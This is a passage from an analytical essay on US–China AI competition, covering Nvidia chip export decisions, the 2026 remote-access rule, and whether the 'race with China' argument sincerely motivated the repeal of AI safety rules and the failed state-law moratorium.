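The Chinese government did not want its companies to depend on Nvidia chips. Lutnick's remark about addiction angered officials in Beijing because it recalled the opium trade that foreign powers forced on China in the nineteenth century. They told developers to avoid the H20, and within weeks the internet regulator had banned purchases of Nvidia chips altogether, Phenomenal World reports.

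Nvidia also had trouble selling the H200 in China at first. Huang joined Trump's delegation to Beijing at the last minute in May 2026, but the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the two sides had not discussed chip controls. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* adds that the Commerce Department had reportedly issued licences for some Chinese buyers, but no H200 had been shipped because the Communist Party was restricting purchases.

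In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the China specialist Lizzi C. Lee described a dispute inside the Chinese government over American chips. China's leading AI companies wanted them because domestic chips could not replace them for some kinds of work. Chinese security officials accepted them only as a stopgap until China could supply its own. These security hawks were more successful in 2025 than their American counterparts.

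Some trade continued. Croucher cites a Reuters report that a Chinese university with military links, blacklisted since 2001, bought two H200s in October 2026 and rented access to more. Two chips make no difference to a country's AI, but the purchase supports IAPS's doubts about controlling who gets AI chips. By December, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, though it still took in $2.4 billion in a quarter from selling less advanced chips in China, according to Faisal.

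Beijing's refusals kept the effect of Trump's approvals small, but they are weak evidence of how much he feared China. When he offered the chips in December 2025, he had no guarantee that Beijing would refuse them, so we have to judge his motives by the offer.

### Tighter rules and Huang's return

Export controls covered shipping chips but generally not renting time on them. A Chinese company could train a model on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing anything. On 15 November 2026 the administration moved to close this gap.

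According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule requires a licence if a seller knows that chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. That is the equivalent of 758 H200 chips, each with a TPP of 15,832. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies there. Trump's officials had said that Biden's diffusion rule offended partner countries, but their own rule singled out five of them. It also removed Biden's controls on exporting the weights of AI models, which the department had not been enforcing.

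The rule is hard to reconcile with the January decision. The government was willing to consider allowing sales of up to 890,000 H200s to Chinese companies, but it now wanted to review any foreign data centre that rented them the equivalent of 758. Both rules use licences rather than bans, so officials could in principle approve the rentals too. Renting abroad had one advantage for China, because Beijing's restrictions on purchases did not prevent it. But Washington can more easily cut off Chinese access to an H200 in Singapore than to one in China.

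Officials had been working on a remote access rule for some time. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* noted that the rule could help the department answer its critics. But the government released it during a crisis over Nvidia. Investigators were asking whether Nvidia chips had reached China through Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that rents computing power to Chinese customers. Megaspeed denies that its chips went to China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the crisis. Croucher reports that in 2025 Nvidia's general counsel telephoned the Commerce official in charge of export controls to ask about the investigation.

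Huang resigned on 12 November. Trump pressed for his return, and Nvidia's board reinstated him eleven days later, saying the government had given it confidence that he posed no risk to national security. China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026) reports that Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, accused Trump of putting his finances before the country's security. Trump owned between $11 million and $55 million of Nvidia stock, and its rise that day may have earned him up to $17 million. The White House said outside institutions manage his portfolio and that he cannot direct them.

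Vance also helped Huang, who told senators that the vice president had offered to make administration officials available to reassure the board, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). A Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Vance had sounded more afraid of China than Trump's other officials, but he may have thought that Nvidia was vital to beating it and that Huang was vital to Nvidia. His help shows that he could fear China and still support the best-known advocate of selling it chips, but it doesn't prove that his fear was insincere.

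Congress, by contrast, moved to tighten export controls. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that legislators put three measures into the 2027 defence bill in July 2026, and that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the White House against them by September. Banks's AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track chips after export, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

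Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last legislator whose agreement the measures needed, and he gave it on 3 December, just before opening a hearing with Huang. Huang admitted that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China but said the company had complied with the law. A few days earlier, Nvidia had announced new safeguards, including software that locates its chips. Huang also defended selling older chips to China where the government allowed it, which Senator Katie Britt, another Republican, called "totally unacceptable".

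### The case for selling

Huang and David Sacks have a stronger argument than the word "addicted" suggests. They argue that China's thousands of AI developers will get computing power anyway, whether by smuggling chips, renting them or using Chinese ones, but that America can influence whose chips they learn to use. Most AI software runs on tools that Nvidia has built up over nearly two decades, and moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. Chinese developers who stay with Nvidia find faults in American tools and improve them, work they would do for Huawei if Washington forced them to switch.

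A ban also gives Huawei a huge home market with no foreign competitor, which it could not easily win for itself. Huawei can use the revenue and experience to build better chips, then sell them abroad with Chinese models. Meanwhile, Nvidia loses money it would have spent on its next generation of chips. On this view, the 2022 controls gave up a permanent advantage for a temporary one. According to Phenomenal World, the controls are at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

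The US could also sell China chips that are a generation old and keep the newest for itself, so that American companies stay ahead and China remains dependent. The US could then threaten to cut off supplies in a crisis, which would not work if China had already learned to manage without them. The White House described its policy in these terms in December 2026, when its spokesman told Newsweek that the administration had been "very consistent" and that the most advanced chips must go to American innovators, "not Chinese shell companies".

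This argument fits Sacks's view that no country is about to gain a permanent lead in AI. Someone who holds that view can sincerely want both to beat China and to sell it chips.

### How well the case holds up

China's refusals suggest that Huang is right about dependence, because Chinese leaders debated whether buying American chips would deepen it and decided the risk was serious. But for the same reason the policy could hardly work. A government that sees the risk can refuse to buy, as Beijing had done by September 2025. When Trump approved the H200 that December, his officials already knew that China was refusing a weaker American chip on these grounds. They could reasonably have hoped that a much better chip would be harder to refuse, but China refused that one too for at least five months.

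The refusals also weaken the claim about Huawei's home market. Beijing can protect Huawei from Nvidia whenever it likes, even if the Americans offer to sell. Their offer can at most make that protection more harmful to Chinese AI companies. This helps the side in Beijing that wants to buy, but it achieves much less than keeping China dependent would.

Huawei's progress is disputed. CFR argues that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should remain. According to Croucher, Epoch AI estimates that about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and roughly 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. If Huawei is that far behind, Chinese developers lack the chips that American companies could sell them, and selling those chips gives away an advantage. If Huawei is close, a ban achieves less, but so does trying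 to keep China dependent on American chips. Defenders of sales can reply that Huawei is weak now and that a ban would help it become strong. But Beijing has been restricting Nvidia anyway, and this argument depends on Beijing letting Nvidia's chips in, which Washington does not control.

The revenue shares fit the argument badly. Taking customers from Huawei would be easier if American chips were cheap in China, but a 25 per cent share gives Nvidia a reason to charge more. To keep the same income per chip, it would have to raise its price by a third (1 / 0.75 ≈ 1.33). With the 15 per cent share, the increase would be about 18 per cent. Nvidia could accept a smaller profit instead, but then it would have less to spend on research. The payment also doesn't make a chip any safer in Chinese hands. The H20 had the same TPP in August, when the government wanted a share of the sales, as in April,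 when it had restricted them over concerns about supercomputers.

The use of chips in trade talks causes a similar problem. In the same month, Lutnick explained the H20 sales both as a way to make China dependent and as a concession in return for magnets. If the sales make China dependent, America gains from each one and has no reason to ask for magnets in return, whereas a concession should involve some loss to America. Both explanations could hold if he thought the sales slightly useful to America and Beijing wanted the chips badly, but Beijing soon showed that it did not want them badly.

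Trade talks seem to explain the timing of the decisions better than the aim of spreading American technology does. The administration restricted H20 sales as Trump raised tariffs, and reversed the restriction as he negotiated over rare earths. It approved H200 sales after he and Xi reached a truce in the autumn. CSIS reports that in December 2025, the month of the approval, the administration also put off sanctions against China because officials worried about the trade deal. Those sanctions were over Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone networks, and were unrelated to spreading American technology.

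The chip sales could reflect a real fear of losing access to Chinese rare earths. American manufacturers, including arms makers, depend on them, and China had shown that it could withhold them. A president with that fear might allow some chip sales to secure rare-earth magnets. But he would then be treating a Chinese lead in AI as the smaller danger, contrary to what the race argument implies.

### Insincerity, another theory or competing factions

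Critics in both parties say the inconsistency shows the race talk is hollow. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, says that Huang's friends in the administration "stand to make a lot of money from selling out". Scissors and Wong (2026) argue in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, written for a conservative think tank, that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits.

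The Commerce Department came close to breaking its own standard. In May 2025 it warned about the consequences of letting American chips train Chinese models. Two months later it promised to license the H20, and in January 2026 it wrote the rule for the H200, which is much better suited to training. The theory that might justify the sales, that they would addict China to American technology, also appeared late. According to Phenomenal World, no major technology company dared to suggest in March 2025 that China should have access to leading American AI hardware. Lutnick presented addiction as a goal only after the administration had decided to sell.

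That is evidence that Lutnick, and perhaps Trump, used the technology-stack argument partly to rationalize the chip sales. It is weaker evidence about Sacks and Krishnan, who supported the sales because they defined winning as market share in general. That definition also suits the industry they came from, so we can't infer from the sales whether they believed it.

No single theory explains all the decisions. Someone who wanted China to depend on American chips would not have restricted the H20 in April 2025 or refused the B30A that autumn, and a security hawk would not have approved the H200. The simplest explanation is that Trump sided with different groups at different times, depending on how his negotiations with Xi were going and who had spoken to him last. Phenomenal World also describes a split within the White House between national security experts and a technology camp led by Sacks.

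The announcement of the remote-access rule supports this explanation. The Bureau of Industry and Security stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely announce that others wrote their regulations, so the statement suggests either that the Commerce Department had lost control of the subject or that it wanted exporters to blame the Treasury and the National Security Council. Lutnick was in trouble by then, and in December the Senate Banking Committee authorised a subpoena in case he failed to appear before it.

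Scott and Krishnan both say America must beat China, but they want opposite policies on chips, and their factions define the race differently. Krishnan measured it by market share. At the December hearing, Scott said the race "is not simply about market share" but about sovereignty, and concluded that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut".

The chip decisions are relevant to the 2025 retreat from safety rules mainly because Sacks, who had the largest part in removing the rules at home, also led the camp that favoured exports. He evidently did not think a large increase in China's computing power would be disastrous, so it is hard to believe he thought requiring a few safety reports would be. He could still have wanted fewer rules to help American companies compete with Chinese ones for customers abroad, in which case rivalry with China was one of his reasons.

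Trump's case is less clear. By December 2025 he was willing to give up some of America's lead in computing power for revenue and a calmer relationship with Xi. In the earlier inequality, that means he was acting as if *L*, the harm from each lost month of the American lead, was modest. But he had revoked Biden's order eleven months earlier, and in April 2025 he was stricter about the H20 than Biden had been. His fear might have been greater at the start of the year and faded as the trade talks went on. The chip sales are therefore better evidence about the December order against state AI laws than about the revocation. He signed the December order within days of approving the H200, and he posted the H200 news on the same day he warned that state rules would lose America its lead.

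## What a government set on beating China would have done at home

Repealing safety rules could help American companies beat Chinese ones only if the rules had been holding them back. Abiri argues that the race argument justifies giving up safety rules only if three assumptions are true: a country that gets ahead in AI stays ahead, safety rules slow companies enough to matter, and being first adds more security than rushing takes away. In Abiri's view, none of them is true.

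### Whether a lead lasts

Abiri has good evidence that leads in AI are short. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. By its scores, the best American model was 9.3 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 and 1.7 per cent ahead in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and, in 2024, almost twelve times as much private investment in AI.

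Some tests exaggerate how close the two countries are. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year, but any gap must shrink once both countries' best models answer nearly every question correctly. The American lead has also grown since. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, writes that American companies regained some of their advantage in the previous year and gives Anthropic's Mythos as an example. But Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the Chinese models released around Lunar New Year 2026 within a few per cent of the leading American ones, at about a tenth of the price.

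*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that followers have an easier job than leaders because they know what works. Followers can also learn from a leader's products through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin April 2 2026* (2026) mentions accusations that the Chinese companies Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai did this on a large scale. According to an article on the legal site Lawfare, the competition has no finish line, so being first at any moment decides little.

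The best answer to Abiri is that even a short lead could be decisive. If AI systems learn to do AI research, a country that reaches that point slightly earlier could improve its systems faster than its rivals and pull further ahead. Amadori and colleagues describe this as a central belief of people who expect one country to dominate through AI. Anyone who holds this belief has a good reason to value every month of lead, but David Sacks did not hold it.

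Sacks cared about market share, so he could also argue that a lead would last because customers may stay with the products they know. There is little evidence for that so far. Users of Cursor, a programming tool, can choose among models from different companies, and in 2025 the most popular model changed nearly every month, according to Asia Society.

### What the repealed duties cost

Abiri is less convincing on whether rules slow companies down. Abiri cites a British scheme that let financial companies test products under supervision and cut their approval times by 40 per cent, and the American drug regulator, whose median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 over several decades. Both examples show that an efficient regulator is faster than a slow one, but companies might have moved faster still with no regulator. Abiri also acknowledges that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking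 law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. Some rules are clearly expensive, so the question is what Biden's rules cost.

The reporting rules put little burden on companies, which had to file reports but never had to wait for permission. When the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly in September 2024, it estimated the work at about 5,000 hours a year for all the companies together. That is the work of two and a half full-time employees, at 2,000 hours a year each. The leading developers had also promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models before release, so they already had most of the information the government wanted.

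Companies can write reports while their models train. But suppose the paperwork delayed each release by a week, which is a generous assumption. Between January 2024 and February 2025, the American lead on Chatbot Arena shrank from 9.3 points to 1.7, or about 0.58 points a month. At that rate, a week's delay would account for about 0.13 points, less than 2 per cent of the 7.6 points America lost over those thirteen months with the order in force. The scores are crude, so these figures are approximate, but the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more before the reports mattered much.

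Opponents of the order had a better objection, that a government collecting test results might later want to approve models, which can take months. Marc Andreessen feared something like this when he said Biden's officials would strangle start-ups. The worry was reasonable, but Trump could have kept the reports and declined to add a licence. The worry also has little to do with China, since people who dislike licensing would have it anyway.

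State laws could have been a heavier burden, because a company might have to follow dozens of different ones. But California's SB 53, the main state law on frontier models passed in 2025, resembled Biden's order. The law, which the governor signed that September, mostly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

In the earlier inequality, *d* × *L* + *r* > *b*, if the delay *d* is close to zero, *d* × *L* is small however much an official fears China. The repeal then has to depend on *r*, the official's other objections. But officials may have believed that the order slowed companies far more than it did, in which case fear of China could still explain the repeal.

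### Whether speed is worth the danger

Abiri tests whether speed makes a country safer over three periods taken from Dario Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony. Within about a year, the main dangers are disinformation and cyberattacks. In one to three years, AI could help people make biological weapons, and after that, humans might lose control of very capable systems. Abiri argues that because a lead lasts months, a country that hurries gets a brief advantage, and its rivals soon have the same dangerous abilities.

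The near-term part of this has little bearing on the 2025 retreat. Abiri's remedies for disinformation are mostly rules for online platforms, such as labels that record where a video came from, and Biden's reporting duties did not cover those. The part about weapons is more relevant, because companies had to tell the government whether their models could help make weapons. Nobody knows how much harm that information would have prevented, but it was cheap to collect, so preventing even a little harm would have made it worthwhile.

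*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues more broadly that racing encourages each side to take risks neither would choose alone. Someone who expects a Chinese victory to be permanent may accept those risks anyway. That position is coherent, but few of Trump's officials took it in public, and Vance came closest to doing so.

### China's own rules

China has had much heavier AI rules than the United States and still caught up, although under the race argument a country with heavy rules should fall behind one with light rules.

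Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, counts more than half a dozen binding national regulations on AI in China. The government began in 2021 with rules for the algorithms that recommend content, then restricted deepfakes. In 2023 it issued a regulation on generative AI systems such as chatbots. A company must register its model and test it before the public can use it. The company asks the model thousands of questions on subjects such as subversion of state power and age discrimination, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be "correct". It must also screen its training data.

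The rules caused delays at first. Abiri reports that Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months. According to Sheehan, some companies switched to industrial uses of AI after looking at the requirements. Approvals later became faster, and by March 2025 companies had registered 346 generative AI services. By then Chinese models were close to the best American ones.

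Sheehan thinks the rules didn't prevent China from catching up, not that they helped it do so. Defenders of the race argument can reply that the comparison is misleading because China's rules mainly regulate speech. They apply to products for the public, so a company could train its next model while it waited for permission to release the last one. A rule on testing for dangerous abilities might interfere more with development.

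They can also say that China progressed because of its money, researchers and chips, and might have progressed faster without the rules. Sheehan agrees that these matter far more than regulation. The Chinese government also did a lot to help its companies. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) used a trained classifier to compare Chinese AI policies with earlier ones, and found that under Xi Jinping 1,147 expanded the earlier policy and 86 restricted it. This count treats a city's modest programme and a national testing requirement as one change each, so it is a poor measure of how heavy the restrictions were. But it fits the view that Beijing mostly promoted AI while regulating what AI systems produced.

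This reply also weakens the race argument, because if money, researchers and chips matter far more than regulation, repealing a reporting requirement gains America very little. A sounder objection is that China was behind, and a follower can tolerate delays that a leader can't. But China caught up despite delays of months, while Biden's order caused delays of days at most.

Chinese officials also adjusted their rules with competition in mind. Their 2023 draft would have required every generative AI service to have a licence and produce accurate output. The final version dropped both requirements but kept registration, security assessments and political controls. Abiri thinks Beijing, too, sacrificed regulation for speed. Its cuts were much narrower than Trump's. A US government worried about delay could likewise have cut only any parts of Biden's order that were slowing companies down.

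### Whether China is racing to AGI

In his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh blamed Americans for the story that China is racing to superintelligence. He claimed that China was not behaving as if it believed AI would one day let the leading country make its lead permanent. He did not rule out such a race, and Amadori and colleagues quote him as finding it "plausible" that AI will eventually make a lead permanent.

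Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) that most of the Chinese government's influential advisers doubted AGI was close, that China's leaders had not made it a national goal, and that there was no sign of a huge state project to build it. Beijing put its effort into the AI+ Initiative, a programme to spread AI throughout the economy, partly to reduce China's dependence on cheap exports. In the United States, by contrast, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had urged Congress in 2024 to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI.

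The five-year plan that China adopted in March 2026 mostly continued this. It mentions AI 30 times, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), and much of the wording comes from AI+ documents. But it also calls for "exploring pathways" to AGI. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the plan's tone "remarkably subdued", while MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlighted a promise of "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI and other technologies.

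Chinese companies are more ambitious about AGI than their government. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not convinced that it will arrive soon and change everything. But she finds that several laboratories name AGI as their goal. Many of their scientists think it will require robots that learn from the physical world, which would take longer than the software-only route American companies favour. Other laboratories already do what Americans would call self-improvement, without using the term. MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. By November, according to jacquesthibs's LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training".

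Most of this contrary evidence comes from 2026, so it can't have influenced the decisions of 2025. Officials who studied China in early 2025 would have found some companies that wanted AGI and a government that mainly wanted factories, hospitals and offices to use AI. That gave them little reason to fear imminent Chinese superintelligence and more reason to worry about market share, which is how Sacks and Sriram Krishnan defined the race. Chinese companies were competing for users worldwide, and The Wire China notes that they were setting the standard for models anyone can download. But safety reports from US companies to the Commerce Department would have done little to help these Chinese companies.

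### Weak arguments and insincere speakers

The race argument was therefore a weak case for repealing Biden's order, but the people who made it may have believed it. People often believe weak arguments, especially ones that support what they already think, and an investor who has spent years complaining about regulation may never wonder whether a particular rule causes any delay.

Failing to check whether China restricts its own companies is a slightly better sign of insincerity, because someone truly worried about relative speed would want to know what slowed China down. When Sacks defended the repeal after DeepSeek's release, he wrote that China would "obviously not" restrict its companies as Biden had, although Reuters had covered China's 2023 rules in English. He may have meant only that China wouldn't impose Biden's particular kind of safety reporting.

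Leaving the claim unchecked is only modest evidence of insincerity. If insincere speakers are twice as likely as sincere ones to do so, the omission raises a 50 per cent probability of insincerity to 67 per cent. It would be stronger evidence if the mistake had survived months of staff work, and to some extent it did. By July the administration knew that Beijing controlled what Chinese models could say, because the Action Plan called for tests of it. But the plan did not discuss whether those controls had slowed Chinese companies, or estimate how much American rules had slowed American ones.

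### Research, visas, electricity and enforcement

A government determined to beat China at AI would want more researchers, more electricity and fewer chips smuggled into China. In 2025 the Trump administration helped with some of these and hindered others.

| Policy in 2025 | Scale | Effect on competition with China | Explanation that doesn't involve China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed research cuts | National Science Foundation budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion | Fewer trained researchers | Smaller government, hostility to universities |
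| Fee for skilled-worker visas | $100,000 for each new H-1B application from abroad | Harder to hire foreign engineers | Promise to reduce immigration |
| Limits on foreign students | New enrolments down 17 per cent that autumn | Fewer future researchers | Promise to reduce immigration |
| Obstacles to wind and solar | One 704-megawatt wind farm stopped when 80 per cent complete | Less power for data centres | Support for fossil fuels |
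| Export enforcement | About $190 million a year for all export controls | Easier smuggling | Old budget limits, trade talks |
| Faster data-centre permits | Projects of at least $500 million or over 100 megawatts | More computing power | Industry demand, dislike of environmental reviews |
| Defence purchases of AI | Up to $200 million each for four companies | Better military AI | Pentagon demand, revenue for AI companies |
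| Testing centre kept | Voluntary tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Better knowledge of American and Chinese models | Useful to companies and agencies |

The research budget is a mixed case. The White House asked to keep spending on AI and quantum computing roughly level while cutting most other science, so officials protected the fields they connected with the race. But AI companies also depend on mathematicians, engineers and doctoral students whom the rest of the budget supports. Congress refused most of the cuts in January 2026. Earlier, the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, had tried to dismiss all federal employees still in their trial period, which meant losing most of the government's AI staff, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The cost-cutters probably weren't thinking about AI, since new employees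 were the easiest to fire.

Immigration policy conflicts with the race argument more plainly. Many of the people who build American AI are immigrants, and Abiri cites a finding that 47 per cent of top AI researchers in 2022 had taken their first degree in China. Fear that Chinese students might steal research could explain why Marco Rubio promised in May 2025 to "aggressively revoke" some of their visas. It doesn't explain the $100,000 visa fee, which applied equally to engineers from India and Canada, or why Trump said in August, during trade talks with Beijing, that he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

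The Action Plan said that China was adding electricity capacity quickly while America was not. Yet solar and wind made up nearly two-thirds of the generating capacity that American developers planned to add in 2025. Trump stopped new federal approvals for wind projects on his first day in office, and in July he signed a tax law that ended subsidies for wind and solar early. His administration also halted a nearly finished wind farm, where work resumed a month later after a judge intervened. Data centres need power at night and on calm days, so there was good reason to build gas and nuclear plants as well, but that need did little to justify halting the wind farm.

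Export enforcement was understaffed before Trump returned. The Commerce Department had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, a region through which smugglers moved many chips. Trump's officials asked Congress to raise the export bureau's budget by more than half, which is evidence of concern about China. But in November 2025, as part of the truce with Xi, they put a one-year hold on a rule that stopped blacklisted Chinese companies from buying through subsidiaries. Policy on chip sales also shifted with the trade talks.

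The policies that did help in the race are hard to interpret, because AI companies wanted most of them. Faster permits and military contracts would have appealed to Trump's officials even if China had been ten years behind. The testing centre is more informative, because safety testing was unpopular with many of Trump's allies, yet his officials kept the staff who did it and directed them toward national security. Sheehan praises the centre's technical skill and its work with OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2025 the centre published a comparison that found DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones. Worry about foreign threats seems to have preserved some safety work.

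Neither Sacks nor Krishnan controlled visas, wind farms or the science budget, so none of this makes them hypocrites. They had even tried to move Trump away from restricting immigration. In June 2024, on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, Trump promised green cards to foreigners who graduate from American colleges. That December, some of Trump's supporters attacked Krishnan for wanting to remove limits on green cards for people from particular countries. Both men may have wanted America to win but lost the argument to officials who cared more about restricting immigration. Their industry also wanted foreign workers, so their stance doesn't prove that they feared China.

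Trump is harder to excuse, because he signed the visa fee, the wind order and the AI orders himself. He stopped the wind approvals on the same day he ended the safety reports. When competing with China conflicted with his aims on immigration, wind power or trade, he usually chose those aims. Repealing Biden's AI order didn't conflict with any of them, and he had already promised to do it for other reasons.

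## How Congress and the public responded to the race argument

Trump could repeal Biden's AI order himself, but he needed Congress to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Many supporters of this moratorium tried to win over legislators by talking about China. If fear of China turns people against AI rules, the legislators most worried about China should have been the most eager to pass the moratorium.

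### The 2025 moratorium

House Republicans put the moratorium into a large tax and spending bill, which the House passed on 22 May without a separate vote on the moratorium. A Republican who wanted the tax cuts would have voted for the bill with or without it. Abiri notes that supporters were already warning that America would lose the AI race to China unless the moratorium passed.

Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the measure in the Senate. Republicans planned to pass the bill by a simple majority, which Senate rules allow only for provisions that directly affect the budget. A plain ban on state AI laws would not have qualified, so Cruz made it a condition of federal funding. According to The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025), states could share in a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if they did not regulate AI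 for ten years. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said a loophole put all $42 billion of federal broadband money at risk. The change satisfied the Senate's rules but gave some Republicans a new reason to object, because they did not want to endanger popular internet grants (Axios, 2025).

Cruz told Republicans that anyone who voted to remove the moratorium would be giving "a massive gift to communist China", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. His Senate Commerce Committee also published endorsements from business and conservative groups in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. One endorser blamed state-by-state rules for holding the country back in the race against China.

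Opponents of the proposed moratorium on state AI laws mostly talked about issues other than the race with China. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted states to be able to protect children and her own state's musicians. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general also objected, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Blackburn agreed with Cruz on a version of the moratorium that would have lasted five years and spared some state laws. Cruz said Trump had called it "a terrific agreement", but Blackburn backed out in less than a day, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

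On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates the opposition. After his deal collapsed, Cruz suggested a voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a recorded one. By then the moratorium was going to fail, so its supporters had nothing to gain by defending it, and Cruz voted to remove his own measure. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it.

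The real split was probably much closer. A few days earlier, the Tribune had reported that most of the Senate's 47 Democrats wanted to remove the moratorium, and had named Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as the most ardent Republican opponents of the measure. If all the Democrats had joined those four, they would have had 51 votes, just enough to remove it. As many as 49 senators may therefore have been willing to vote for the moratorium until the deal fell apart, though we can't tell how many of them cared about China.

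Few of the Republicans who opposed the moratorium denied that China was a threat. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said in AP's *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban* that all conservatives wanted to beat China but had "different prescriptions for doing so". Adam Thierer, the policy analyst who first proposed the moratorium, attributed its defeat to conservatives' hostility toward big technology companies. He had proposed it in 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, so alarm over R1 can't have inspired the idea, though it may have helped the moratorium pass the House.

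Trump did not fight hard for the moratorium. Mike Davis, a conservative activist who called it an "AI amnesty", told AP he had texted the president advising him to stay neutral, despite pressure from David Sacks, Howard Lutnick and Cruz. After the vote, the White House said Trump fully supported the bill without the moratorium. He evidently cared more about his tax cuts. He returned to state laws in December with his own order.

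### Positions on rules and on chips

A legislator whose main fear was China should want tight limits on chip sales and, if the race argument is right, few AI rules at home. The table compares what some of the most active legislators did on both issues.

| Legislator | State AI laws | AI chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | Campaigned against the moratorium | Proposed a ban on AI trade with China in January 2025 |
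| Elizabeth Warren, Democratic senator | Voted to remove the moratorium | Accused Huang's allies in government of "selling out" |
| Jim Banks, Republican senator | Voted to remove the moratorium | Wrote the GAIN AI Act |
| Tim Scott, Republican senator | Voted to remove the moratorium | Agreed to new chip limits in December 2026 |
| John Moolenaar, Republican representative | Voted for the House bill that contained the moratorium | Objected to the government taking a share of sales |
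| Ted Cruz, Republican senator | Wrote the Senate version, then voted to remove it | Welcomed the end of Biden's worldwide limits on chip exports |

Hawley is the clearest example of a security hawk who also wanted AI rules. By September 2026 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had a bill that would require the Energy Department to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Hawley evidently didn't think such tests would make the US lose the race to China, or he thought they were worth the risk. Warren is a less useful example, because she favours regulating most large companies and would probably have opposed the moratorium anyway.

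The votes of Banks and Scott are weak evidence because 99 of 100 senators, including Cruz, voted the same way, so the vote can't be used to compare senators who fear China with those who don't. Moolenaar's vote is also weak evidence, because he was voting on taxes and spending at the same time.

Legislators who wanted both preemption and more chip sales to China are harder to find. Cruz comes closest because he opposed Biden's diffusion rule, but that rule limited sales to most of the world, so someone could oppose it and still want to keep chips from China. The combination was more common in the administration. Sacks favoured both, and so did Lutnick, who wrote that the moratorium would let American companies build technology for the military "without interference from anti-innovation politicians" and within weeks was defending H20 sales to China.

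### Murphy's charge and a defence

Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, called the race argument a "fraud" in an essay after the moratorium failed. According to Axios, he wrote that companies promoted it for profit. He had visited Silicon Valley in March, where AI companies and investors told him that beating China was worth any sacrifice. He had also watched executives such as Sam Altman support regulation in his office, then back away from it once Trump returned to power.

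The executives' change of position is Murphy's best evidence. China was already a rival when they were asking for rules, so fear of China alone doesn't explain why they stopped, but the arrival of a new president who disliked regulation does. However, the American lead had also shrunk since then, and an executive could have sincerely changed his mind for that reason. Murphy, who may run for president in 2028, also has his own reasons to attack unpopular companies.

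Murphy also conceded that the argument "feels correct on its face" and that America should want the jobs and political power that would come from dominating AI, but he thought regulation would help America get them.

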